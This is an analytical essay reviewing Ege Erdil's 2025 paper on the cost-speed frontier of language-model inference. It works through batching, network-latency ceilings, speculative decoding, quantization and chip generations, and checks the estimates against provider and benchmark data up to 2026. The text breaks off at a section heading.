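# Ege Erdil's "Inference economics of language models" (2025) and how its estimates have held up

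## What the paper asks, and why a model's speed has a ceiling

Ege Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* is a theoretical paper on what it costs to run a large language model at a given speed. Erdil wrote it at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and it came out on 5 June 2025. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and running a trained model to produce them is called inference. Anyone who runs a model for many users at once has to trade speed against cost, because the same chips can answer a few users quickly or many slowly. Erdil set out to find, for a given model and chip, the lowest possible cost per token at each serial speed, which is the number of tokens per second that one user receives for one request. Plotted on a graph, those points form the cost-speed frontier.

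Erdil opens with two questions that he thought published work could not answer. The first is an engineering question. A company might run Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, giving each user 70 tokens per second while using 15% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Is that good, or could the company improve one figure without hurting the other? The second question is theoretical. An argument from 2022 implied that each doubling of cost should give four times the speed, so why does nobody serve models much faster?

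Erdil gives conditional estimates for specific models on specific chips, mostly the H100. The paper contains no dated forecasts and no discussion of AI agents. Erdil collected the market data on speeds and prices between April and August 2024, roughly a year before the paper appeared.

### How a model produces a token

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole input in parallel. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes a full pass through the network because it depends on all the tokens before it. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) make the same division in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, their study of how to serve Google's PaLM models. Erdil's question about speed concerns decoding.

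A chip's main tasks in each pass are to fetch the model's weights (the parameters, billions of stored numbers) from its main memory and to multiply the current token's data by them, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With long inputs, it must also re-read the KV cache, a large store of results for earlier tokens, but the simple version of Erdil's theory leaves that out.

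With only one user, reading the weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Memory Bandwidth Constraints Imply Economies of Scale in AI Inference* (2023) gives an example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters spread over 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity.

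The remedy is batching, in which the chips read each weight once and apply it to many users' tokens. With a batch size of 100, meaning 100 requests in one pass, utilization in that example rises to about 20%. A single conversation can't fill a batch, because its second token has to wait for its first. Users don't wait long for a batch, though. Reiner Pope, lead author of the PaLM study and now head of the chip company MatX, compared batches to trains in a blackboard lecture, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026). A train leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, so a request that just misses one gets its token at most about 40 milliseconds later.

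### The ceiling on one chip

Erdil starts with a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, running on a single chip with short inputs. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one occupies, and b the batch size. The chip has a memory bandwidth of B, the bytes per second it can read from its main memory, and performs C operations per second. Token latency, the time between one output token and the next, is then

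token latency = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

cost per token, in chip-seconds = token latency / b

The first term in the maximum is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic for b users. A chip can do both at once, so the total time is that of the slower one.

With a small batch the slower job is reading. Extra users then cost nothing: everyone's latency stays at pN/B, and more people share the bill. This free ride ends when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at a batch size of

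b* = pC/2B

Past b*, each added user slows down all the others without lowering the cost per token, so an operator with more requests than that does better to start another copy of the model. The formula for b* does not include N, so the best batch size is the same for small and large models.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second. With two-byte weights, b* is about 303. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, so its weights take up 16 gigabytes. Reading them takes 4.85 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 206 tokens per second. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $2.69 if one user has the chip alone and just under one cent if 303 users share it. With 606 users, the price is the same but each user's speed falls to 103 tokens per second.

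In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope put the balance point at around 300 for most GPUs, roughly stable from NVIDIA's A100 through the H100 to the B100. He said operators usually go to two or three times that because real hardware falls short of its rated efficiency. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, need proportionally larger batches.

### Steinhardt's argument that speed should be cheap

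The limit of 206 tokens per second applies to a single chip. If two chips split the weights, each has half as much to read. The instance size is the number of chips that jointly run one copy of a model, and the theoretical question is how far an operator can increase it.

Splitting a language model across more chips can make it run much faster, according to the analysis in *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?* (2022) by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The work inside a model is mostly multiplication by large matrices, and an operator can cut a matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. Suppose the operator halves the side of every block and also halves the batch. Each chip then has an eighth of the arithmetic to do, but still a quarter of the reading and a quarter of the network traffic. If these three tasks were well balanced before, a pass now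 takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units sit idle for half of it. One copy of the model occupies four times as many chips and serves half as many users in a quarter of the time, so each token costs twice as much. A second round of halving gives sixteen times the original speed for four times the original cost per token. In general, a k-fold drop in utilization gives a k²-fold gain in speed.

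Steinhardt estimated that an A100 takes four or five microseconds per matrix multiplication. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 of these in sequence, so he estimated that a full pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds. That is more than 1,400 tokens per second, without accepting higher costs for more speed.

Steinhardt (2023), in *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?*, used this rule to estimate how fast models could run in 2030. He forecast that they would work at five times human speed, taking 380 words per minute as the human rate of thought. Applying the rule with k = 5, he estimated that paying five times as much per operation would let the same model run at 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens per second at his conversion of 1.33 tokens per word. He thought the rule would hold for speed-ups of at least a hundredfold.

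In his 2022 analysis, Steinhardt acknowledged that latency would eventually become the bottleneck, put it at a few microseconds per layer, and set it aside. Erdil gave such delays more weight. In a short January 2024 post, *Processor Clock Speeds Are Not How Fast AIs Think*, he pointed out that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication and about 100 to do one efficiently. A pass with 200 efficient multiplications in a row takes 20 milliseconds, which caps the speed at 50 tokens per second. This doesn't refute Steinhardt, because the cap applies only to operators who use the chips efficiently and he proposed giving that up, but Erdil's 2025 paper has a better answer.

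### What the chips wait for

When several chips share a matrix multiplication, each may end up with only part of a sum. The chips must then add up their partial results and share the total before the next multiplication can start, an operation called an all-reduce. However little data the chips send, an all-reduce involves a fixed delay, called network latency. A standard layer of a language model has four matrix multiplications in sequence. The first prepares the inputs to attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. The second processes attention's output, and the last two are in the feedforward block. In a large instance, each of the four needs its own all-reduce.

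The delay also grows with the number of chips in the instance. If R chips form a ring, their results must travel around it twice, in R − 1 steps each time. Erdil assumes one microsecond per step, about the best that NVIDIA's communication software allows. In a large instance it is better to slice the weight matrices along both dimensions, so only about √n of the n chips take part in any one all-reduce. Each all-reduce therefore takes about 2(√n − 1) microseconds.

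Write W for the time that a single chip would need to read all the weights. Write D for the number of layers, times four all-reduces, times one microsecond. At the best batch size the arithmetic takes exactly as long as the reading and adds nothing, so

token latency = 2D(√n − 1) + W/n

More chips shrink the second term and swell the first. There is thus a fastest instance size even for a customer to whom money is no object, and past it more hardware makes the model slower. Setting the derivative to zero gives D/√n = W/n², and from that

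n* = (W/D)^(2/3)

minimum token latency = 3 · D^(2/3) · W^(1/3) − 2D

(This holds if W is larger than D. If it isn't, a single chip is fastest.)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so D is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. Its weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and W is 42.4 milliseconds. The ratio is about 133, and 133 to the power of two thirds is 26 chips. Each of them spends 1.63 milliseconds per token reading weights and 2.62 waiting on the network. The total of 4.26 milliseconds means about 235 tokens per second; Erdil's own table has 234, a matter of rounding. Other instance sizes, put through the same equation, show how the ceiling comes about:

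| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Network delay (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost per token, relative to the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 | 7.8 |

The last few tokens per second are expensive. Going from 16 chips to 26 raises the speed by 7% and the cost by half. At 64 chips, the customer pays three times as much as at 26 and gets a slower answer.

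Erdil's ceilings for other models on H100s are 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, 148 for GPT-3, 86 for PaLM 540B, and 56 for GPT-4, whose architecture he took from an analysts' report. Steinhardt's estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model was six times Erdil's, on an older chip. Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed is higher than every ceiling in Erdil's list, though he was writing about the hardware of 2030, and the ceiling depends on the network as much as on the language model. If a step took a tenth of a microsecond, the same equation would give a ceiling of about 1,000 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, on some 120 chips. So the k² rule is right about memory and arithmetic, but it stops working once the all-reduces take up a large part of each pass, which happens early on 2024 hardware.

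### What follows from the formula

For large models the −2D term matters little, and latency is roughly proportional to D^(2/3) · W^(1/3). Adding layers increases latency more than making them wider, because each layer adds four delays as well as more weights to read. In dense models, the number of layers usually grows approximately as the fourth root of the parameter count. Their latency therefore rises with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

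Erdil checks the rule against PaLM. From a chart by Pope and colleagues, he takes best latencies of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling the 4 milliseconds by the square root of model size gives 11 and 33 for the two larger models. He calls the agreement almost exact, which is true between the smallest and largest models, but the evidence is three points from one family of models on Google's TPU chips. Pope and colleagues had also estimated a square-root relationship from the same chart, so Erdil's contribution is to explain a known pattern. His own table fits the rule well from 70 billion parameters upward and badly below that. By the rule, Llama 3 8B should be three times as fast as Llama 3 70B, but in the table it is four times as fast, largely because it has 32 layers and the larger model has 80.

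The formula also implies that doubling memory bandwidth helps less than halving the network delay. Memory bandwidth enters only through W, under a cube root, so doubling it cuts token latency by about 20%, while halving the network delay cuts latency by about 37%. Memory bandwidth is the main limit when a model runs on one chip, as hobbyists find, but Erdil argues that at scale the delay within and between machines is the tighter constraint.

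Erdil's evidence is Groq, a company whose chips read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the H100's rate. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and in the 2024 market data Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on NVIDIA hardware. I would not rely on this too heavily when choosing a chip, because Groq's chips have about 230 megabytes of memory each and pass work along a chain of many chips, so bandwidth is far from the only difference.

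This simple theory understates the cost of top speed. For a large model, it puts the cost of the fastest possible setup at about three times the minimum that the arithmetic alone would require, and for Llama 3 70B the table above has 2.6. Erdil says this result is unrealistic, because actual costs vary far more between slow and fast service. The equation counts the delay of each all-reduce but treats the network's capacity as infinite, although the amount of data to send grows with the batch. Erdil estimates that with a batch of 100, on an eight-chip machine and for a model slightly wider than Llama 3 70B, sending the data adds some 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. Over 320 all-reduces that is about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the entire 4.26 milliseconds in the worked example. An operator who wants speed therefore has to shrink the batch well below b*, and then the time spent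 reading the weights is split among fewer users. The full version of the theory includes this effect.

Most of the other simplifications Erdil acknowledges also raise the estimated speeds. The equation omits the time needed to launch an all-reduce, which matters most for small models, and it ignores attention, which is reasonable only for short inputs. It allows any number of chips, including fractions, but a real operator needs a number that divides the matrices evenly. The √n is also mildly optimistic, since some all-reduces involve more than √n chips. A provider may also prefer a slower, cheaper setup to the fastest one.

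At least two omissions instead make the theory underestimate speed. It assumes one full pass through the model per token, but speculative decoding can avoid this by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. It also assumes that chips sit idle during network delays, when they could be loading the next weights into the small, fast cache beside their arithmetic units. A layer of Llama 2 70B takes up about 1.75 gigabytes and an H100 has 50 megabytes of this cache, so by Erdil's count 35 chips could hold a whole layer. A larger instance could overlap most of the network delay with reading weights.

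## The full model and its check against the 2024 market

Unlike the simple theory, Erdil's full model accounts for the network's limited capacity, the time it takes to start an operation, attention, and mixture-of-experts models. He calculates token latency for many combinations of instance size and batch size, converts the chip time into dollars, and keeps the cheapest setup at each speed.

### What the full model adds

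In outline, for an instance of n chips,

token latency = fixed delays + data transfer + max( bytes read / nB , operations / nC )

The model still takes the maximum of reading time and arithmetic time, but the bytes read now include the KV cache. Erdil also assumes that real chips sustain only 75% of their rated memory bandwidth B and 70% of their rated arithmetic speed C. Rent stays at $2 per H100-hour. As in the simple theory, communication time is added to the maximum. Chips could start on the first pieces of a result while the rest was arriving, but then each piece would incur the fixed delay.

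The fixed delays occur four times in every layer. Each time, the chips need about 4 microseconds to launch a matrix multiplication and then have to complete an all-reduce. If the n chips sit in m machines of up to eight chips each, the all-reduce takes

6.8 + 1.2 · (√(n/m) − 1) + 10 · log₂√m microseconds

The 6.8 microseconds are the fixed startup time. Each additional participating chip within a machine adds 1.2 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of participating machines adds 10. Only about √m of the m machines join any one all-reduce, so going from one machine to two in total adds 5 microseconds.

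These constants come from the tuning code of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between chips. The machine-learning framework PyTorch reproduces them in *comm_analysis.py*: 6.8 microseconds to start, 0.6 for a step within a machine and 5 for a step between machines. The last two count double because results travel up a tree of chips and back down. NCCL uses such numbers to choose its settings, and NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU-to-GPU Communication* warns that the default settings are not always the best. So the constants are general estimates, and Erdil concedes in a footnote that a provider with better communication code could beat them.

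One of Erdil's results, for Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights on seven chips with a batch of 109, shows how the terms add up. The launches and all-reduces take 4.1 milliseconds, sending the data takes 2.0, and reading the weights takes 4.1. The arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds but happens during the reading, so it adds no time. The total of 10.2 milliseconds gives about 98 tokens per second, close to the 99 in Erdil's table. About 60% of each pass goes to launches and communication. The full model puts the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights at 152 tokens per second, while the simple theory would put it at 308.

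The printed equations are less reliable for setups that span several machines. Erdil multiplies the traffic inside machines by m in his derivation but by √m in his final list. The two versions of this term are equal for a single machine but differ by a factor of 3.5 for an instance of 100 chips.

Mixture-of-experts models need two changes. Their feedforward blocks consist of many separate subnetworks, the experts, and each token uses only a few of them. With one user, the chips read only that user's experts. As the batch grows, other users' tokens call on other experts, and the expected share that the chips must read is

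1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 8 of 256, so s is 32. The chips read 3% of the experts for one user, 64% for 32 users and practically all of them for 250. The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly and independently over the experts, which is not quite true of DeepSeek-V3, because it also has a shared expert that every token uses.

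The other change is in how an operator divides the model among chips. Slicing a matrix across more chips means more chips must add up partial results. If whole experts sit on different chips, a token's data travels only to the chips that hold its experts and back, so the traffic stops growing once there are more chips than active experts. Erdil therefore splits the model by expert first and slices matrices only when there are more chips than experts. This helps only with the feedforward blocks, because attention has no experts.

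Operators can also put different layers on different chips, which helps fit a large model into memory. This rarely matters for a fast service on H100s. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so a service that generates more than 41 tokens per second must leave some of each chip's memory empty.

### Speculative decoding

All of this still assumes one pass of the large model per token. Speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gets several tokens out of one pass without changing the distribution of the output. It works in rounds:

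1. A small draft model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all γ in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each. This takes little longer than processing one token, as long as reading the weights is the slower job.
3. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small one gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). A token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.4 survives four times in five.
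4. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the part of the large model's distribution that exceeds the small model's, and a new round begins.

Let a be the chance that the system accepts a drafted token, and let t_P and t_Q be the times for one pass of the large and the small model. Erdil treats acceptances as independent, and then

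mean latency per token = (t_P + γ·t_Q) / V, where V = (1 − a^γ) / (1 − a)

V is the expected number of tokens per round. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds for the large model and 2.5 for the small one, which is roughly what the full equations give for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B on the same seven chips. With four drafted tokens and 80% acceptance, V is 2.95. A round takes 20 milliseconds, so each token takes 6.8 milliseconds on average, and the user gets 148 tokens per second instead of the 100 from the large model alone.

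Erdil's formula leaves out a token that the system can add when the large model accepts the whole draft. The pass that checks four drafted tokens also gives the large model's probabilities for a fifth, so if all four are accepted, the system can sample the fifth without another pass. Leviathan and colleagues therefore use γ + 1 instead of γ in the exponent, as do recent treatments such as *Beneath the Tokens* (2026). With this change, V in the example rises to 3.36 and the speed to 168 tokens per second. Erdil's formula is correct for the procedure he describes, but that procedure loses some speed by not using the extra token.

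Drafting also takes relatively more time in his model than in the original experiments. Leviathan and colleagues mostly used draft models about a hundred times smaller than the target, with passes that took less than 5% as long. They made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 3 70B, but it has 32 layers compared with 80, and every layer adds the same fixed delays. Rejected tokens also waste arithmetic. Ignoring the time and operations used for drafting, Leviathan and colleagues calculate that drafting five tokens at a time with 80% acceptance gives 3.69 times the speed but takes 1.63 times the operations.

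Erdil did check the acceptance rate, using the probabilities that some providers return for the tokens they generate. He compared these for pairs of Llama models and found rates between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the pair and the prompts. He uses 0.8 throughout.

It is less clear how much Llama 3 70B gains from speculative decoding, because the paper gives three different figures. Latency falls by half in one passage, while speed rises by 66% at a fixed cost per token in another. The table shows 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens without speculation and 95 at $0.51 with it, a gain of 38%. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the text and table both show speed doubling, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, though the price in the table also rises by 12%. Real gains at a given speed can be much larger. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding*, the cost of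 running DeepSeek R1 on H100s falls from $3.39 to $0.85 per million tokens at 26 tokens per second per user.

The same table contains the answer to the paper's opening question about the company that gets 70 tokens per second at 15% utilization. In Erdil's setup without speculative decoding, eight chips serve 127 users at 69 tokens per second each. That takes about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, or 15% of the chips' rated capacity. The company is almost on the frontier and can only do better by changing its method, such as by adding a draft model.

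### Which point on the frontier buyers choose

A frontier alone doesn't determine what a provider will sell. Erdil assumes that a token's value to customers rises with its speed to the power α, so that they pick the service with the highest

speed^α / price

If α is 3, a buyer will pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. All providers of a given model should then end up at the same point on the frontier, where 1% more speed costs α% more per token. Such a buyer would always want more speed under Steinhardt's rule, by which four times the speed costs twice as much. The buyer reaches a stopping point only because network delays make the frontier steeper.

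Erdil reports that α has to be about 3 for the model to be consistent with the 2024 market data, but the caption of his main table gives 4. He also uses α for the acceptance rate of speculative decoding. The table below compares the fastest possible setup for each language model with the one such buyers would choose.

| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Chips at maximum | Chosen tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
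| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

The costs can be calculated from the other columns. For Llama 3 70B, seven chips at $2 per hour cost $14 per hour, or 0.39 cents per second. They produce 136 × 107, or about 14,550, tokens per second, so a million tokens cost $0.27. Recalculating the other rows this way gives prices 4 to 6% below the printed ones.

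DeepSeek-V3 is the only model whose fastest setup uses fewer chips than its economical one. The fastest setup serves a single user, so the chips read only 3% of the experts, and 14 chips can do that quickly. The economical setup needs 54 chips because serving 247 users means reading nearly all of the experts.

Every row uses Llama 3 8B as the draft model. Speculative decoding requires both models to share a token vocabulary, so Llama 3 8B could not draft for GPT-4, Mixtral or DeepSeek-V3. For those three, it stands in for a hypothetical draft model of the same size, and the 80% acceptance rate is a guess carried over from the Llama family.

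### Fewer bits and newer chips

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, shortens the time for reading weights but leaves the fixed delays alone. By the cube root in the simple theory, half the bits should therefore give 26% more speed. The full model gives slightly less for Llama 3 70B without a draft model:

| Weights | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
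| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 83 | $0.70 | 13 | 136 |
| 8-bit | 99 | $0.37 | 7 | 109 |
| 4-bit | 122 | $0.23 | 4 | 90 |

The larger effect is on price, which nearly halves at the first step. Smaller weights reduce the number of chips from thirteen to seven, few enough to fit into one machine. Erdil considers quantization most useful when it gets a model across such a boundary. Llama 3.1 405B is an extreme case. At 16 bits, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 that eight H100s hold, and with a draft model it costs $7.33 per million tokens on 23 chips. At 8 bits, it fits into one machine, costs $1.31 and runs only 14% slower.

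The 16-bit row for Llama 3 70B gives 83 tokens per second at $0.70, but the table on speculative decoding gives 69 tokens per second at $0.52 for the same model. The different exponents in the captions, 4 for the first table and 3 for the second, don't explain the conflict. A higher exponent favors a faster and more expensive setup, but even with an exponent of 3, the faster setup scores 29% higher. The slower one would win only with an exponent below about 1.6. Perhaps the tables come from different versions of the program. The code Erdil released with the paper contains a more general model than the printed equations, so the equations are not enough to determine which exponent or version produced each table.

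Erdil also uses 8-bit Llama 3 70B to compare three generations of NVIDIA chips, at hourly rents of $0.42 for the V100, $1.50 for the A100 and $2.10 for the H100. From the frontiers he derives a rule that each generation gives about 25% more speed at the same cost per token, with half as many chips per instance. The maximum speeds are 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s, 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s, which are gains of 26% and then 15%. The rule therefore averages two rather different steps, the second of which raised top speed much less. It also depends on rental prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to chip design.

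### The 2024 providers

Erdil took his market data from Artificial Analysis' *LLM API Providers Leaderboard*, a site that measures the speed of hosted models several times a day. In spring 2024 it listed seven offers of Llama 3 70B. Groq's was the fastest, at 303 tokens per second, but Erdil leaves it out because it runs on Groq's own chips. Fireworks' was second, at 143 tokens per second (Erdil gives about 150) and $0.90 per million tokens.

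The simple theory allows this offer, because its ceiling is 234 even with 16-bit weights, but the full model puts the offer outside the frontier even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something like it. With a draft model, the full model's ceiling rises to 189 and the offer fits. The inference is plausible because the technique was well known by then, but he has no direct evidence that Fireworks used it, and faster communication code could also explain some of the gap.

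The paper ends by claiming that the model accurately predicts many facts of the market "without having been fit to the data". This is true of the hardware side, where the delays, bandwidths and layer counts come from specifications and NVIDIA's code. But Erdil chose α to match the providers, and the model needed speculative decoding because an observation contradicted the version without it.

Even the fitted α explains little of what providers did. Excluding Groq's, four of the six Llama 3 70B offers ran at only 32 to 44 tokens per second. If α were 3, a token from Fireworks would have been worth 88 times as much as one from the slowest provider, at 1.4 times the price. The slowest provider would then have had no customers. Buyers evidently differ in how much they care about speed.

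The figures for the other models show how far the modelled setups were from the real offers. Those for Llama 3.1 405B come from an autumn 2024 copy of Artificial Analysis' *LLM API Provider Leaderboard*, and the rest come from a spring 2024 copy. The table leaves out Groq and SambaNova, which have their own chips.

| Model | Modelled choice | Fastest offer | Cheapest offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
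| Llama 3 70B | 107 tokens/s at $0.27 | 143 at $0.90 | 32 at $0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 at $0.54 | 79 at $1.20 | 47 at $0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 at $1.31 | 91 at $5.00 | 22 at $1.79 |
| GPT-4 | 61 at $4.53 | 20 at $37.50 | 16 at $37.50 |

The market prices are averages over three input tokens and one output token, while the modelled costs are for output alone. Output tokens usually cost more, so the real gap between price and cost is often wider than these figures suggest. GPT-4's output sold for $60 per million tokens, 13 times the modelled cost, but this hardly tests the model because OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret. Erdil relied on an unofficial report by Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, in which GPT-4 runs on A100s, not H100s. An error in the assumed architecture, the older chips or a high profit margin could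 each explain the gap, and their effects can't be separated using the data.

Speeds also changed for reasons unrelated to hardware limits. By September 2024, Fireworks was serving the successor model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, at 68 tokens per second and still charging $0.90. FriendliAI reached 123 tokens per second on ordinary NVIDIA chips and charged $0.60. These figures come from FriendliAI's *Llama 3.1 70B API Providers Comparative Analysis* (2024), the company's own blog post, which uses Artificial Analysis data.

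Erdil can answer that he set out to find a limit. He compares his model to the "roofline" models that programmers use to judge how close their code comes to the best a chip can do, and *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) also classes it as one. On that reading, only an offer beyond the frontier would contradict the model, so a slow or expensive provider doesn't, and α doesn't affect where the frontier lies. *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B* reports that SambaNova's service for that model ran at 129 tokens per second. This is faster than Erdil's ceiling of 122, but it doesn't count against his model because that ceiling is for H100s.

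Providers have ordinary reasons to fall short of such a limit, since the modelled costs assume full batches at all hours and no profit. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* cites an experiment on NVIDIA's A800 chips in which costs fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. A provider with few customers therefore pays far more per token than the costs on the frontier.

This defence works, but it makes the 2024 comparison a weak test, because nearly any slow and expensive service is compatible with a limit. The only offer on NVIDIA chips that Erdil reports as challenging the frontier is Fireworks' Llama 3 70B, and he had to add speculative decoding to his model to account for it. DeepSeek-V3 came out after he had collected his data, so the prices and speeds of 2024 did not influence his ceiling of 215 tokens per second for that model.

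## Speeds and prices measured since

Controlled benchmarks run a known model on known chips, so they can test Erdil's technical estimates directly. A performance model fitted to many such runs can test his constants, such as the fixed delay in each forward pass. Commercial speeds and prices are mainly evidence of what buyers want, because providers rarely disclose their hardware or profit margins.

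### A measured cost-speed frontier

MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, introduced MLPerf Endpoints in 2026. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it replaces single scores with curves of throughput against speed per user. Erdil's theory predicts a similar kind of curve. In November 2026 MLCommons published a curve for NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two points far apart on it, and NVIDIA (2026) gives one in between. NVIDIA's point is for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 chips. The totals suggest the other two points come from the same model and setup.

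| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second per user | Cost per token, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 61 |

The third column is the second divided by the first. NVIDIA quotes a higher average speed, 50.4, for the middle row, so the third column is better for comparing rows than for finding exact speeds. The last column assumes the same number of chips throughout.

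Raising the speed from 32 to 40 tokens per second, a 27% increase, raises the cost per token by 18%. Raising it from 40 to 161 multiplies the cost per token by 51. Over the whole range, cost rises roughly as speed to the power 2.5. Steinhardt's k² rule has an exponent of 0.5, which would make the relative cost in the last row 2.2 instead of 61.

The requests in this benchmark come from coding and office agents and have long inputs. Long inputs add KV cache reads that batching can't share between users, which raises the cost of slow service. With short inputs, which Erdil mostly assumes, the cost gap between slow and fast service would probably be even wider.

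The exponent is similar on an older chip, NVIDIA's B200. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports results from an open benchmark that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, runs on close to a thousand chips. On the B200, DeepSeek R1 costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125. The cost rises sevenfold for 2.5 times the speed, an exponent of 2.1. Erdil's central claim, that extra speed soon becomes very expensive, therefore holds on two chip generations he did not model.

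### The 25% rule

Erdil left open whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100, would continue his trend of 25% more speed at equal cost. Blackwell did much better than that on DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second.

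These ratios compare tokens per dollar at equal speed, so they must be converted to compare them with Erdil's rule, which is about speed at equal cost. If cost per token rises as speed to the power β, a chip that is g times as fast at equal cost will deliver g^β times as many tokens per dollar at equal speed. Judging by the two measured curves, β seems to be between 2 and 3. The ratio of 9.7 would then correspond to between 2.1 and 3.1 times the speed at equal cost, far more than a 25% increase.

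The figure of 65 is a less reliable guide, because at 116 tokens per second the H100s are probably close to their maximum speed, where costs rise so steeply that even a slightly faster chip looks much cheaper. Number formats also matter, since the largest gains come from comparing 4-bit weights on Blackwell with 8-bit weights on the H100. With 8 bits on both, the best result for GB300 racks, the later Blackwell version, falls from 100 times the H100's throughput to 65 times. But the change of format doesn't explain why the rule fails, because in Erdil's model halving the bits raises speed by only about a quarter.

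Part of the explanation is that NVIDIA changed more than the chip. An H100 machine links eight chips directly, while a GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 Blackwell chips. Erdil's formula for the all-reduce shows what this does to the fixed delay for an instance of 72 chips:

nine machines of eight: 6.8 + 1.2 · (√8 − 1) + 10 · log₂√9 = 24.8 microseconds

one group of 72: 6.8 + 1.2 · (√72 − 1) = 15.8 microseconds

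If Erdil's H100 constants also apply to Blackwell, the saving for DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, is 2.2 milliseconds per pass at four all-reduces per layer. Sending the data is also faster. Patel and colleagues put the direct links at 900 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction, compared with 50 to 100 for the network between machines.

The larger group helps most at moderate speeds. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in a GB200 rack produces nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip machine. At 130 the advantage almost disappears, and the rack costs more per token. Very fast service uses small batches, which fit on eight chips. Patel and colleagues also found that at high speeds GB300 racks do no better than eight-chip B300 machines joined by an ordinary network, because fixed delays, rather than link capacity, limit the speed. Erdil's fastest setup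 for DeepSeek-V3 is likewise smaller than his economical one.

Group size also explains some of the largest speedups that vendors report. In NVIDIA's *Speed Demon*, a 72-chip GB200 rack has up to 30 times the throughput of an eight-chip H200 machine on Llama 3.1 405B, so the gain per chip is at most a little over threefold.

### How much software moves the frontier

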